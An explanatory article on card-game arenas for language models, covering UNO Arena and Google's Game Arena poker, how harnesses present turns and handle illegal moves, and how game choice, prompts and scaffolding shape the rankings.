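# Card-game arenas for language models: how head-to-head play measures sequential decision-making, and what it adds to static tests

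## What a card-game arena is and what it tries to measure

A card-game arena is a test in which large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a card game against one another. A program called a harness deals the cards, describes the situation to each model in words, reads the model's move and applies the rules. Once the models have played enough games, the arena's builders rank them by total wins or chips. Arenas often use UNO, the family game with coloured cards, and two-player Texas hold'em poker.

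The builders hope to measure sequential decision-making, which means making a series of choices in which each one changes the later situations and options. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a domino effect in *UNO Arena for Evaluating Sequential Decision-Making Capability of Large Language Models*, and it can occur with only a few cards. In UNO, players get rid of cards by matching the face-up card in colour or number, or by playing a Wild, which can go on any card and lets the player name the next colour. The first player with no cards left wins.

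Suppose Ann and Ben are near the end of a game and the face-up card is a red 3. Ann holds a red 9, a green 4 and a Wild. Ben holds a red 6, a green 8 and a blue 4. Ann can play either the red 9 or the Wild. If she plays the red 9, Ben can only play the red 6. Ann then plays the Wild and calls green, Ben has to play the green 8, and Ann wins on her third turn with the green 4. If she starts with the Wild instead, again calling green, Ben plays the green 8, Ann the green 4 and Ben the blue 4, and Ann can't play her red 9 on her third turn. Calling a different colour would not have helped her unless she drew a lucky card. Both opening moves were legal and got rid of one card, so a scorer who looked only at that turn would see no difference between them.

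Ann's first turn is a decision point, a moment when a player must choose among two or more legal actions. Ben never reaches one in the winning line of play, because he has exactly one playable card on each turn.

Ann also has to play without seeing Ben's hand, so she cannot work out the winning line as a reader can. She can use only the number of cards he holds, the cards already on the table and what he has done so far. A game like this has imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gave this as the reason Google DeepMind added poker to its chess tests, arguing that people outside games rarely decide with complete information.

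Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is a familiar example. PokerBench, which *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists among its forerunners, is a static benchmark of 11,000 poker situations with solutions from game theory. In these tests, a wrong answer to one question does not affect the next. In an arena, models play matches against each other, and a bad call on one card leaves the model with fewer chips for the next.

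(The word has a looser use too. Chatbot Arena, a well-known ranking site, collects people's votes on which of two answers they prefer. No game takes place there, and no rule settles who won.)

A match is a series of games, or in poker a series of hands, between the same models, which the organisers score as a whole. In a round-robin every model plays a match against every other, so *n* models need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a poker round-robin with ten models, which played 20,000 hands in each of the 45 pairings, or 900,000 hands in total.

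### The rules of UNO

An UNO deck has 108 cards. Each player starts with seven, the rest form a face-down draw pile, and one card turned face up starts the discard pile. On each turn a player must match the top of the discard pile by colour, number or symbol, or play a wild card. A player who has nothing that fits draws a card.

| Card | Copies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number cards, 0 to 9 in four colours | 76 | None |
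| Skip | 8 | The next player loses a turn |
| Reverse | 8 | Play changes direction; with two players it works as a Skip |
| Draw Two | 8 | The next player draws two cards and loses a turn |
| Wild | 4 | The player names the next colour |
| Wild Draw Four | 4 | The player names the next colour; the next player draws four cards and loses a turn |

A player may use the Wild Draw Four only when holding no card of the current colour, but can bluff because nobody else sees the hand. The next player may challenge. A bluffer who is caught draws the four cards, while a challenger who is wrong draws six.

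Under Mattel's 2001 UNO instructions, the winner of each hand scores points for the cards left in opponents' hands, and the first player to reach 500 wins. If the draw pile runs out, the players reshuffle and continue. Qin and colleagues shortened the game for their arena. Each game is a single hand, and if the draw pile runs out, the player with the fewest cards wins, so a game can have more than one winner. The models make three kinds of choice: which card to play, which colour to name after a wild card, and whether to challenge a Wild Draw Four.

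### Heads-up no-limit hold'em and bb/100

Heads-up is the poker term for a game between two players. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards from a 52-card deck. Five shared cards then go face up on the table, first three together (the flop), then one (the turn), then one more (the river). Whoever makes the better five-card hand from the seven available cards wins the pot, which is all the chips the two players have bet on that deal.

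The players bet before the flop and again after each of the three stages, so a hand has up to four betting rounds. A player facing no bet can check (pass without betting) or bet. A player facing a bet can call (match it), raise, or fold. In a two-player game, a fold ends the hand and the other player takes the pot without showing any cards, so a weak hand can win. "No-limit" means a player may bet any amount up to all the chips in front of them.

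Each player must put in chips before seeing any cards, so that there is a pot to compete for. One puts in the small blind and the other the big blind, normally twice as much, and they swap roles every hand. The player with the small blind acts first before the flop and last in every later round.

In the Game Arena set-up, the blinds are 1 and 2 chips, and each model starts every hand with 200 chips, or 100 big blinds. In a short hand, model A might pay the small blind and model B the big blind. A raises to 6 chips in total and B calls, which makes a pot of 12. After the flop, B checks, A bets 8 and B folds. A wins the 6 chips that B put in, or three big blinds.

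Poker players measure results over many hands in bb/100, the number of big blinds won per 100 hands:

bb/100 = 100 × (net chips won ÷ size of the big blind) ÷ number of hands

A model that is 1,200 chips ahead after 2,000 hands with a big blind of 2 has won 600 big blinds, or 30 big blinds per 100 hands (30 bb/100). Dividing by the blind and the number of hands lets a reader compare results from games with different stakes and lengths.

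A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind as the small blind and a whole one as the big blind. That averages 0.75 big blinds per hand, or −75 bb/100, which is a useful baseline. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' round-robin of ten models, chosen as of February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with about +47 bb/100 over 180,000 hands. The smaller GPT-5 mini came last with about −95 bb/100, worse than if it had folded every hand.

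### Why researchers turned to games

Researchers turned to games because they had grown unhappy with question sets. When every strong model gets nearly every question right, a test can no longer tell them apart. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make this complaint about MMLU and about GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Test questions also circulate online and end up in training data, so a model may simply recall an answer. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the 2025 post that launched Game Arena, Google conceded that it can be hard to know whether a model is solving a problem or remembering it. Qin and colleagues added a third objection, the most relevant to arenas: the questions in a static benchmark do not depend on the model's earlier answers, so the test cannot measure the consequences of a choice. Games seem to address all three problems. Each shuffle gives a new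 position, opponents get stronger as models improve, and every move changes what comes next. The rules also determine the winner, so organisers don't need the human or AI judges that other researchers had tried, who tend to favour long or flattering answers.

The people who make this case are mostly the people who build the arenas. Parts of it are true almost by definition, such as the claim that a move in UNO changes the next position. Other parts need evidence, including the claims that the scores separate the models and that they reflect sequential decision-making more than knowledge of a famous game. The boldest claim is that the abilities games exercise are relevant outside games. Google calls planning and adapting in a game "analogous" to the thinking that science and business require, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the abilities as directly applicable to problems such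 as supply-chain planning and disaster response. Neither supports this with measurements outside the games.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the concerns about saturation and leakage in static tests and partly extended them to games. A game benchmark that its organisers run only once can also go stale as the models and the software around them change.

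### From poker programs to language models

Games served as tests of AI long before language models could play them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran until 2018, matched programs built only for poker against one another. Such programs reached their high point in heads-up no-limit hold'em in January 2017, when Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, defeated four professional players. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper about another poker program, records the result in a note. So a language model that plays poker badly is failing at something machines can do. The interesting question is whether a system that wasn't built for the game can play it from a description in words.

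UNO Arena followed in 2024. Qin and colleagues set five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, against each other and against simpler players, such as one that picked cards at random. In August 2025 Google and Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with a chess exhibition for eight models. The exhibition was a knockout, where one bad match can eliminate a strong player, and the organisers based their lasting rankings on a separate round-robin with over a hundred matches for each pair.

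Game Arena added poker in February 2026, along with Werewolf, a conversation game with hidden roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published their report on 900,000 hands of poker that September. Two months later, Plomecka and colleagues described Game Arena as having ten games and 39 models. Poker is the only one of the ten played with an ordinary deck of cards, and it accounted for 72.5 percent of the money the organisers spent on running the models.

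### The parts of an arena

An arena result reflects both the quality of a model's choices and factors that have little to do with it, and much of the design work goes into separating the two. The choice of game determines how many decisions a model faces and how much luck is involved. The harness matters because a model can lose through a badly formatted reply as easily as through a bad card. Seat order matters too, since the player who moves first may have an edge. To reduce the effect of the shuffle, organisers can play more hands or deal the same cards twice with the players swapped. If that isn't enough, they can estimate the luck in a result and subtract it.

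A win or a loss reveals little about which decisions were good, so some arenas also score individual moves. Organisers also have to combine the match results into one ranking, which shows only how the models compare with each other. Fixed opponents, ranging from one that moves at random to one close to perfect play, provide an outside reference. All of this is needed to judge what an arena adds to a static benchmark and whether it is worth the money.

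## Choosing the card game

A model can only show a skill in a game that requires it. Planning ahead matters little in a game that ends after two moves, and reading an opponent matters little when the opponent's moves reveal nothing. The better player must also win often enough for the organisers to notice. Arena builders therefore have to consider how many decisions a match contains, how many options each decision offers, how players hide and reveal their cards, how many people play, and how much the result depends on the shuffle.

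Qin and colleagues say they chose UNO because of problems with the alternatives. Leduc Hold'em, a miniature version of poker, gives players too few decisions. Werewolf is hard to score before the game is over. Dou Dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, has too many possible moves because, they write, players can use any combination of their cards. UNO seemed to avoid these problems, with dozens of moves in a game and only a few options at a time.

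### How many decisions a game contains

The Leduc Hold'em deck has six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then one shared card goes face up and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared one wins; otherwise, the higher card wins. An information set is a situation as one player sees it, so deals that look the same to that player count as one. Leduc Hold'em has only 936 information sets, according to *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025). Zha, Lai and colleagues (2019) put the number for UNO at about 10^163 in their paper on *RLCard*, a toolkit for training programs to play cards.

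Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) recorded the lengths of many thousands of games in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* They had programs play the games to produce training data for language models.

| Game | Players | Turns per game | Turns per player | Legal actions per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
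| UNO | 2 | 42.3 | 21.2 | 3.1 |
| Dou Dizhu | 3 | 37.3 | 12.4 | 10.1 |

The opponents in the two-player games moved at random, which probably shortened the poker hands because a random player often folds. Even so, Qin and colleagues are right that Leduc Hold'em is short, since a game of UNO has nearly twelve times as many turns.

Many of those turns involve no choice, though. Wang and colleagues kept only the winner's turns with at least two legal actions, which gave them 410,000 turns from 50,000 games of UNO. That is about eight decision points per game for the winner, or perhaps fifteen if they also excluded games won by the random player (their description is unclear on this). Both numbers are well below the 21 turns in the table but far above what a hand of Leduc Hold'em provides.

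No-limit hold'em, the poker game in Google's Game Arena, is about as short as Leduc Hold'em. Organisers can collect more decisions by playing more hands, but this doesn't produce a long chain of consequences, because every hand in Game Arena starts afresh and a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. In UNO, a player who wastes a Wild card early on may lack it twenty turns later.

Long games cost more to run because the organisers pay for the models' replies. If the harness asks for a reply on every turn, a thousand replies cover about 24 games of UNO, each ending in a win or a loss. At the lengths in the table, the same number would cover about 265 hands of poker, each with an amount won or lost.

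### How many options a player has

In Dou Dizhu, two players called Peasants form a team against a third, the Landlord, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Each play must follow one of several patterns, such as a single card, a pair, three of a kind or a run. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021), which describes a program for playing the game, reports 27,472 possible plays across all hands and shows an example hand with 391 legal ones. A player who follows someone else usually has to beat the previous play with the same pattern, which cuts the options sharply, and the average in the table above is only ten.

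Ten options are still three times as many as in UNO, and Dou Dizhu occasionally has turns with hundreds, which makes its decisions harder to score. UNO Arena judges a decision by comparing many simulated continuations of each legal action, so every extra option adds computation. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their decision scores suit only games with few possible actions.

They also thought that so many moves would be too hard for the language models of the time. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. GPT-4o won 18 percent of its Dou Dizhu games against a simple rule-based program, and the best of the six commercial models they tested won 34.5 percent. But when they trained three small models on 3.1 million moves from eight card games, all three won between 85 and 88 percent. Language models can evidently handle that many moves, and the wide spread of results is an advantage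 for an arena.

The extra options also give a good Dou Dizhu player more chances to play cleverly. A player who puts down three kings may add one spare card, called a kicker. Choosing the wrong kicker can break up a run the player needs later and lose the game.

### Valet's comparison of 21 games

Goadrich, Morenville and Piette (2026) point out in *Valet* that researchers often pick a game because people in their region play it, or give no reason. This makes it hard to tell how far a result depends on the game. *Valet* collects 21 traditional card games, including Whist, Hearts, Go Fish and Leduc Hold'em, with their rules written in RECYCLE, a language for describing card games to a computer. Each game's file fixes the number of players, the deck, the deal, the legal moves and who can see which cards. Software packages often implement the same game with different rules, and using a shared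 set of files removes those differences.

Goadrich and colleagues list seven ways in which card games hide and reveal information. Cards can be face up for everyone to see, face down and hidden from everyone, or visible only to the player holding them. In a few games, the backs of the cards differ and show what type they are. Moving a card can also reveal information. When a Rummy player picks up a face-up card, everyone sees it and can remember that it is in that player's hand. In Cuckoo, players exchange private cards, so each knows something about a neighbour's hand. A move can also reveal what a player holds: a Hearts player who doesn't follow suit has no cards left in that suit. An arena for testing how well models reason about their opponents needs a game with plenty of these clues.

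To compare the games, they ran each one 100 times with every player moving at random. They then ran each another 100 times with the first player using Monte Carlo tree search, a standard way of choosing a move by simulation, while the others still moved at random. Before each move, the first player guessed the unseen cards ten times and, for each guess, simulated 100 continuations per available option. A choice among five cards therefore took 5,000 simulations.

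| Game | Players | Sources of information, besides cards that everyone or no one can see | Length | Options per decision | Search player against random players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Eights | 3 | Private hands | Varies | Moderate | Little difference |
| Go Fish | 4 | Private hands, cards taken in public, clues from moves | Varies | Many | Little difference |
| Hearts | 4 | Private hands, clues from moves | Fixed | Many for the player who leads, fewer for the others | Search player scores better |
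| Rummy | 2 | Private hands, cards taken in public | Much longer than most | Moderate | Largest gap of the 21 games |

Most of the 21 games last between 10 and 100 decision points. Rummy lasts longer, largely because random players waste turns on moves that achieve nothing. The search player avoided such moves and often finished with zero points, the best possible score. Players have many more options in Go Fish, yet searching through them hardly helped. The number of options is therefore a poor predictor of how much skill a game rewards.

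The last column depends on the search player as well as on the game. Goadrich and colleagues suspect that the search player did badly in Go Fish and Crazy Eights because it ignored what earlier moves revealed. In their version of Crazy Eights, a player may draw only when no card in hand fits, so every draw shows the others that the player had no such card. A search player that kept track of the draws might have done better.

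### How much room UNO leaves for skill

Crazy Eights is the game in the collection most similar to UNO. Players match the top card by suit or rank, and an eight works like UNO's Wild card. Valet's rules page, *Crazy Eights*, lists UNO as a similar game. A small gap between search and random play in Crazy Eights therefore suggests that the gap may also be small in UNO, and results from UNO itself support this.

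Zha and colleagues trained two programs for RLCard on the results of their own games. Both made only minor progress in UNO against random players. When the two programs played each other 10,000 times, the better one averaged +0.0428 per game, with a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, which is about 52 wins in every 100 games.

Romano Martinez and Roberts (2025), in *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, tested four language models against a random player, in most cases over 10,000 games. The best model won 52.1 percent of its games, compared with 48.96 percent for a random player in the same seat. Romano Martinez and Roberts describe this gain as close to the 4.28 percent improvement of the better RLCard program, but that program's figure comes from games against the other trained program, so the two aren't comparable.

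Their models also had little chance to reason, because the software only read off the one-letter answer each model rated most likely. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it won 63.2 percent of 500 games against a random player. The weakest of their five models won 48.8 percent. Over 500 games, luck can easily shift either figure by four points, but it can't explain the gap between them. Wang and colleagues' best trained model did about as well as GPT-4, winning roughly 63 percent of its games.

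So UNO does reward skill, though the range of results is narrow. None of these studies included a player known to be close to perfect, so we can't tell whether 63 percent is near the limit. In 2019 the RLCard programs made only minor progress in Dou Dizhu too, but two years later DouZero beat every earlier Dou Dizhu program it met and ranked first among 344 on a public leaderboard. The game had plenty of room for skill, and the earlier programs were weak. The same could be true of UNO, but no one has shown it. Until someone builds a much stronger UNO player, an arena that uses the game needs many matches to tell two good models apart.

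### Why several games are safer than one

The organisers of the MindGames competition, held at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, started from the abilities they wanted to test. As they explain in *MINDGAMES* (2026), they were interested in whether models can work out what other players know and intend. They chose four games that differ in what players can see and in whether the players' interests conflict:

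- **Colonel Blotto** has two players, who secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. Their interests are directly opposed.
- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma** has three players, who talk and then privately choose to cooperate with or betray each other, over several rounds.
- **Codenames** has two teams of two. One player on each team gives one-word clues so that the other can find the right words on a board.
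- **Secret Mafia** has six players with secret roles. A minority tries to eliminate the rest without giving itself away.

None of these uses an ordinary deck, but the reasons for choosing them also apply to card games. The chosen games average between 5 and 10 turns, so the organisers gave up the long chains of decisions that led Qin and colleagues to choose UNO in exchange for more variety.

Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, which were language models plus any software the teams had built around them. In the final stage, invalid moves occurred in none of the Prisoner's Dilemma games, 8.5 percent of Colonel Blotto games, 38.6 percent of Codenames games and 50.3 percent of Secret Mafia games. Every Codenames error was an illegal clue, which ended the game immediately. The organisers trust the rankings for Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto. They think the Codenames ranking partly reflects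 how well models follow rules, and that an agent could rise in Secret Mafia just by surviving other agents' mistakes. A small group of models made an unusually large share of those mistakes. If Secret Mafia had been the only game, the organisers would have had no cleaner ranking to compare it with.

A model's skill has less effect on its result when there are more players. In a two-player game the result depends on one opponent, but in Secret Mafia it depends on five other players, some of them teammates. Skill also matters less in UNO with more players. When Romano Martinez and Roberts put one random player at a table with two rule-following programs, the random player still won 28.6 percent of the games, not far below an equal share of 33.3 percent.

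Different games may also draw out different kinds of reasoning. In *Game Reasoning Arena*, Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025) sorted the explanations that models wrote for their moves by searching for words such as "opponent" and "block". Kimi K2 wrote almost entirely about its opponent in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game than Leduc Hold'em, but gave a wider mix of reasons in Connect Four. The sorting method is crude, and a model's explanation may not match how it chose the move.

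Wang and colleagues' training experiments give firmer evidence. They trained a small model on Dou Dizhu alone, and its win rate in that game rose from 9 to 81 percent, while its UNO score stayed at 0.032. A copy trained only on Leduc Hold'em improved at no-limit hold'em from 1.25 to 7.58 on RLCard's scale. Skill carried over mostly between games with similar rules. An arena with two kinds of poker is therefore less informative than one with poker and Dou Dizhu. This is also one reason to expect the models' ranking to change from game to game.

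Adding games does not stop a team from training for the test if it knows the games in advance. The team In2AI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the MindGames games and came first in the track that combined Colonel Blotto, Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames. It finished ahead of entries that used GPT-5, a far larger general model that had no special training for the games. To compare general models, organisers could keep some games secret or change the rules shortly before the matches. A rule language such as RECYCLE would make such changes easier.

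## How a language model takes its turn

A language model receives and produces only text, so on every turn the harness has to describe the game in text and convert the model's reply into a move. Whoever writes the harness decides how to describe the cards, how much earlier play to include and what to do with a reply that breaks the rules. Because of these decisions, two arenas can get different results with the same game and the same models.

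### One decision in Game Arena's poker

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a complete hand in the form in which their models see it. GPT-5 mini has the small blind and holds two tens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the big blind and holds a queen and a four. GPT-5 mini raises to 6 chips and Claude calls. The flop brings a queen, a seven and a six, so Claude has the better pair. Claude checks, GPT-5 mini bets 4 and Claude calls. Both check after the turn, an ace. The river is a four, which gives Claude a second pair, and Claude bets 10 into a pot of 20. GPT-5 mini now has a decision to make, and the harness takes it through these steps:

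1. The harness writes out the hand so far: the blinds, both players' chips, GPT-5 mini's own cards, the shared cards and every bet. The earlier hands of the session come before this.
2. It sends the text to the model along with standing instructions about the aim of the game.
3. The model has up to an hour to reply with its reasoning and then an action, which the harness picks out of the text.
4. The harness checks the action against the rules. Claude has bet, so a check would be illegal. So would a raise to 15, because a raise must add at least as much as the bet before it.
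5. After an illegal action, the model gets one more try. If that is illegal too, the harness checks on the model's behalf, or folds if there is a bet to answer.
6. The harness updates the chips, saves a snapshot of the game with the model's explanation, and moves on.

GPT-5 mini called and lost 20 chips on the hand. If it had given two illegal replies in a row, the harness would have folded for it, and it would have lost only 10. But over many hands, a model that never gave a legal reply would do roughly as badly as the player who always folds, at about −75 bb/100.

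The text follows the layout of hand records from PokerStars, an online poker site. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose it because these records circulate widely, so models have probably seen many of them in training, and they wanted to test poker skill rather than the ability to read an unfamiliar notation. Their chess prompt gives the position as a compact string of letters and numbers. As a similar safeguard, it also lists all the moves so far, since some earlier models misread the string but could follow the moves.

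### The stated aim

The poker prompt instructs the model to maximise expected value, which is the average result of a choice if the same situation came up many times. In the hand above, GPT-5 mini has to pay 10 chips for a chance at the 30 already in the pot. If it wins with probability *p*, the expected value of calling is

30*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 10

so calling beats folding whenever *p* is above one in four. Without a stated aim, a model could reasonably decide to protect its chips or to play an entertaining game, and a low score would then say little about its skill. The chess prompt asks for the strongest move for the same reason.

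Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also included advice in the poker prompt, which they wrote with the help of professional players. They tell the model to start from game-theory-optimal play, a balanced style that gives opponents nothing to exploit, and to depart from it only when the opponent shows a weakness. They also ask it to explain its choice using ideas such as pot odds, the calculation in the last paragraph. In pilot runs without this request, models often gave no strategic reason. Game Arena therefore measures how models play poker with a little coaching, and doesn't test whether they would think of balanced play on their own.

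### What the model remembers

Game Arena divides its poker matches into episodes of 100 hands. The chips reset after every hand, but the model can read everything that happened earlier in the episode. A hand that reaches the river takes about thirty lines of text, so the history may run to a couple of thousand lines by the end of an episode. Competitions between older poker programs mostly avoided such long records by treating each hand separately. Language models can read the record as ordinary text, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted to see whether the models would use it to adapt to their opponents.

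To make an opponent's habits much easier to spot, the harness reveals both players' cards after every hand, including hands that end in a fold. A model that folds to a bluff therefore learns that it was bluffed and has the hand on record for the rest of the episode. This makes the game slightly different from the one people play, and it reduces the advantage of a model that is good at guessing hidden cards from the betting alone.

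The bb/100 figure pools all 100 hands, so a model that adapts well can get the same score as one that simply starts strong. Comparing each episode's early and late hands would help to tell them apart.

The history also shows the players' real names, so GPT-5 mini is told that it is facing Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's play might be influenced by training data about its rival, or by an assumption that a "mini" model is weak. With labels such as Player 1 and Player 2, it would have to learn about its opponent from the play. The effect may be tiny, but it would be easy to check by replaying some matches with the names hidden.

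Some arenas have the model make each decision with no memory of earlier ones, and others let it keep notes from one hand to the next. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran tournaments between seven language models and found that lasting memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude.

### When a reply breaks the rules

In Game Arena's chess, a model that proposes an illegal move is told only that the move was illegal. It gets three more attempts and loses the game if they all fail. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted these retries, which they call "rethinks".

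| Model | Chess rating | Rethinks per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | Under 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | Usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | More than 5, often more than 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | More than 5, often more than 10 |

The ratings are strength scores calculated from the match results, with the weakest model set to zero. The strongest model almost never needs a second try and the two weakest need many, though there are exceptions. GPT-5.2 breaks the rules less often than o3 but has a lower rating, so strategy must account for part of the difference in ratings.

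The two abilities are hard to separate, even with the counts. Models needed more retries against stronger opponents. In games with many retries, only 10 to 20 percent of them came in the first half, probably in part because models had memorised common openings. A frequent mistake was to leave the king in check. Better opponents presumably give check more often and create more complicated positions, which makes it harder to find a legal move.

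A loss through illegal moves counts the same as a loss by checkmate. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, played in one Game Arena chess competition, 78 percent of its losses came from illegal moves. The model's result reflects its ability to keep track of the pieces more than its ability to plan.

Lou and colleagues then measured how much the model could gain from better software. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks whether a move is legal. The model revised the code an average of about 14 times per game, using reports of the program's errors in practice games. German Whist, a card game for two, was among the hardest and took 43 rounds of revision. The finished checker rejected illegal moves and prompted the model for another move. In test runs of 145 text-based games, it let no illegal moves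 through.

In matches across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker beat plain Flash 64.8 percent of the time. It also won 56.3 percent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 percent. The underlying Flash model was the same with and without the checker, so a change in the harness alone put a small model ahead of a larger one.

Other arenas penalize failed replies less severely. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model whose replies keep failing forfeits its turn and the game goes on. A harness can also substitute a random legal move. But a random player wins nearly half its UNO games against a single opponent, so with this rule a model that rarely gave a usable reply would look almost average.

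*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models for poker, reports a test in which the harness made more than half of one model's moves. The harness looked for the action in a marked box in the reply, and it checked or called if it found none or if the reply ran past 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Over 100 hands, this happened 125 times to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that reasons at length, and only 107 of its replies were usable. The version of the same model without the long reasoning had 277 usable replies and no failures. The length limit is the likely cause of the thinking model's failures.

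### Listing the legal moves

Organisers can prevent most illegal moves by listing the legal ones in the prompt, as Cipolina-Kun and colleagues do in Game Reasoning Arena. Their harness is built on OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source collection of games, which tracks the state, checks moves and assigns rewards. Game Arena also uses OpenSpiel for its chess and poker but doesn't list the legal moves, so readers can infer little about how hard an arena's turns are from its game engine.

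The Kuhn poker prompt in Game Reasoning Arena is a few lines long. The model reads that it holds a jack, that the betting so far consists of one check, and that the pot has two chips, one of them its own. It can choose 0 to check or 1 to bet. It must write its reasoning and its choice as two labelled fields, with the reasoning first so that it can't make up an explanation for a choice it has already written down. The sample prompt contradicts itself by asking for a reply of only 0 or 1 and, a few lines later, a reply of only the two fields. The software searches the reply for the pattern it needs, so it may still accept a move from a model that follows the wrong line. An arena with a stricter parser would record an error that its own prompt had caused.

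Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) varied the harness in *LLM CHESS* while keeping the game and the opponent the same. In their standard version, a model plays Black against an opponent that moves at random. The model can view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. They ran 30 games for each change. A score of 50 means equal wins and losses.

| Harness | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
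|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| No way to see the legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves of the game added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, so the model only has to move | 71.7 | 96.7 |

With only 30 games, luck could shift any of these figures by as much as 18 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The gap between the two models varies much more, from less than 2 points when the prompt includes the earlier moves to 50 points when the models can't access the legal moves. o4-mini came first every time, but in a larger field several other models could score within a 50-point gap, and the ranking would then depend on which harness the organisers picked.

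o4-mini did better both when the list was always there and when it was never there. Knowing the legal moves was probably not its problem. The standard version makes the model hold a short conversation with the software before each move, and that seems to be where it went wrong.

In the wider results of Kolasani and colleagues, the 29 models without extended reasoning lost an average of 72 percent of their games by failing to give a valid reply, and were checkmated in fewer than 3 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones break the rules less often, but a test that counts both kinds of loss together will always rank weak models mainly by how reliably they give valid replies.

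Listing the legal moves may lead a model to analyze a position less. *ChessArena* (2025) found that models scored better with the list and made almost no illegal moves, but they tended to skip the analysis and name a move at once. When Qwen3 was given the same position without the list, it went through the pieces one by one and found a better move. The evidence for this drawback is a few examples, which are too few to generalize from but are a reason to test both versions. The list also improved results in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), where a model trained to play tic-tac-toe earned an average reward of 0.75 with it and 0.45 without.

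In card games, whether to give the model a list of legal actions depends on the rules. An UNO player has about three legal actions per turn, and listing them reveals little strategy. In no-limit poker, a raise can be almost any size, so a full list would be impractically long. A shortened list, with perhaps three sizes of raise, would make part of the decision for the model, since choosing the size of a bet is a large part of playing well. Game Arena's decision to leave the list out makes more sense for poker than for UNO.

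### How much of the thinking the prompt can do

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the language model poker advice as well as a list of options. Experienced players on the research team wrote the advice, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. On each turn, ordinary software identifies the situation, adds only the relevant advice to the prompt and narrows the options to a few sensible ones, from which the model chooses. The team tested three models against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to perfect poker, for at least 5,000 hands in each condition. They also ran the software without a language model, always taking the first option it offered.

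| Player | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With the expert library (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| The library with no language model | | −13.2 |

The library cut the models' losses by 49 to 61 percent. The two Claude models also changed places, although the gap between them is within the margin of error both times. In the last row, the library alone, which is a set of written rules, did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. That complicates reading a poker score as a measure of reasoning. The models still contributed something, since GPT-5.5 with the library lost less than half as much as the library alone.

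Li and colleagues think that the models already know the poker concepts but fail to pick the right one for the situation. Their experiment fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because the software also reads the cards correctly, removes bad options and supplies precise advice that a model may never have learned. Either way, an arena score measures a model and its harness together. Game Arena's short prompt comes closer to measuring how a model handles a new problem with little preparation. A library like this one measures how well a model can play after experts have done a lot of work to help it, which matters more to someone who wants to build a good poker player.

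### Letting the model write the player

A model can also write a program that plays in its place. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had leading models write poker bots in Python and improve them over five rounds. The bots then played six-player tournaments, repeated several times to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. The better models generally wrote balanced or aggressive bots, while the weaker ones wrote more defensive bots.

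According to the project's own description, *huskyholdem bench*, each bot must contain a function that receives the state of the hand and returns an action, and other functions that run at the start and end of each round. The organisers' software runs every bot in a sealed environment, seats six of them at a table for 1,000 rounds and ranks the models by the money their bots win.

Having the model write a bot avoids several problems described earlier in this section. No one has to decide how to describe the hand in words, and the bot can't lose its place in a long history. It is also far cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost Li and colleagues about 30 cents a hand, or about $300 for 1,000 hands, while a finished bot plays for almost nothing. But the test now measures whether the model can foresee the situations that will come up, turn its knowledge of poker into working code, and find the faults, rather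 than what it does when it faces a difficult hand. The bot adapts to its opponents only if the model programmed it to.

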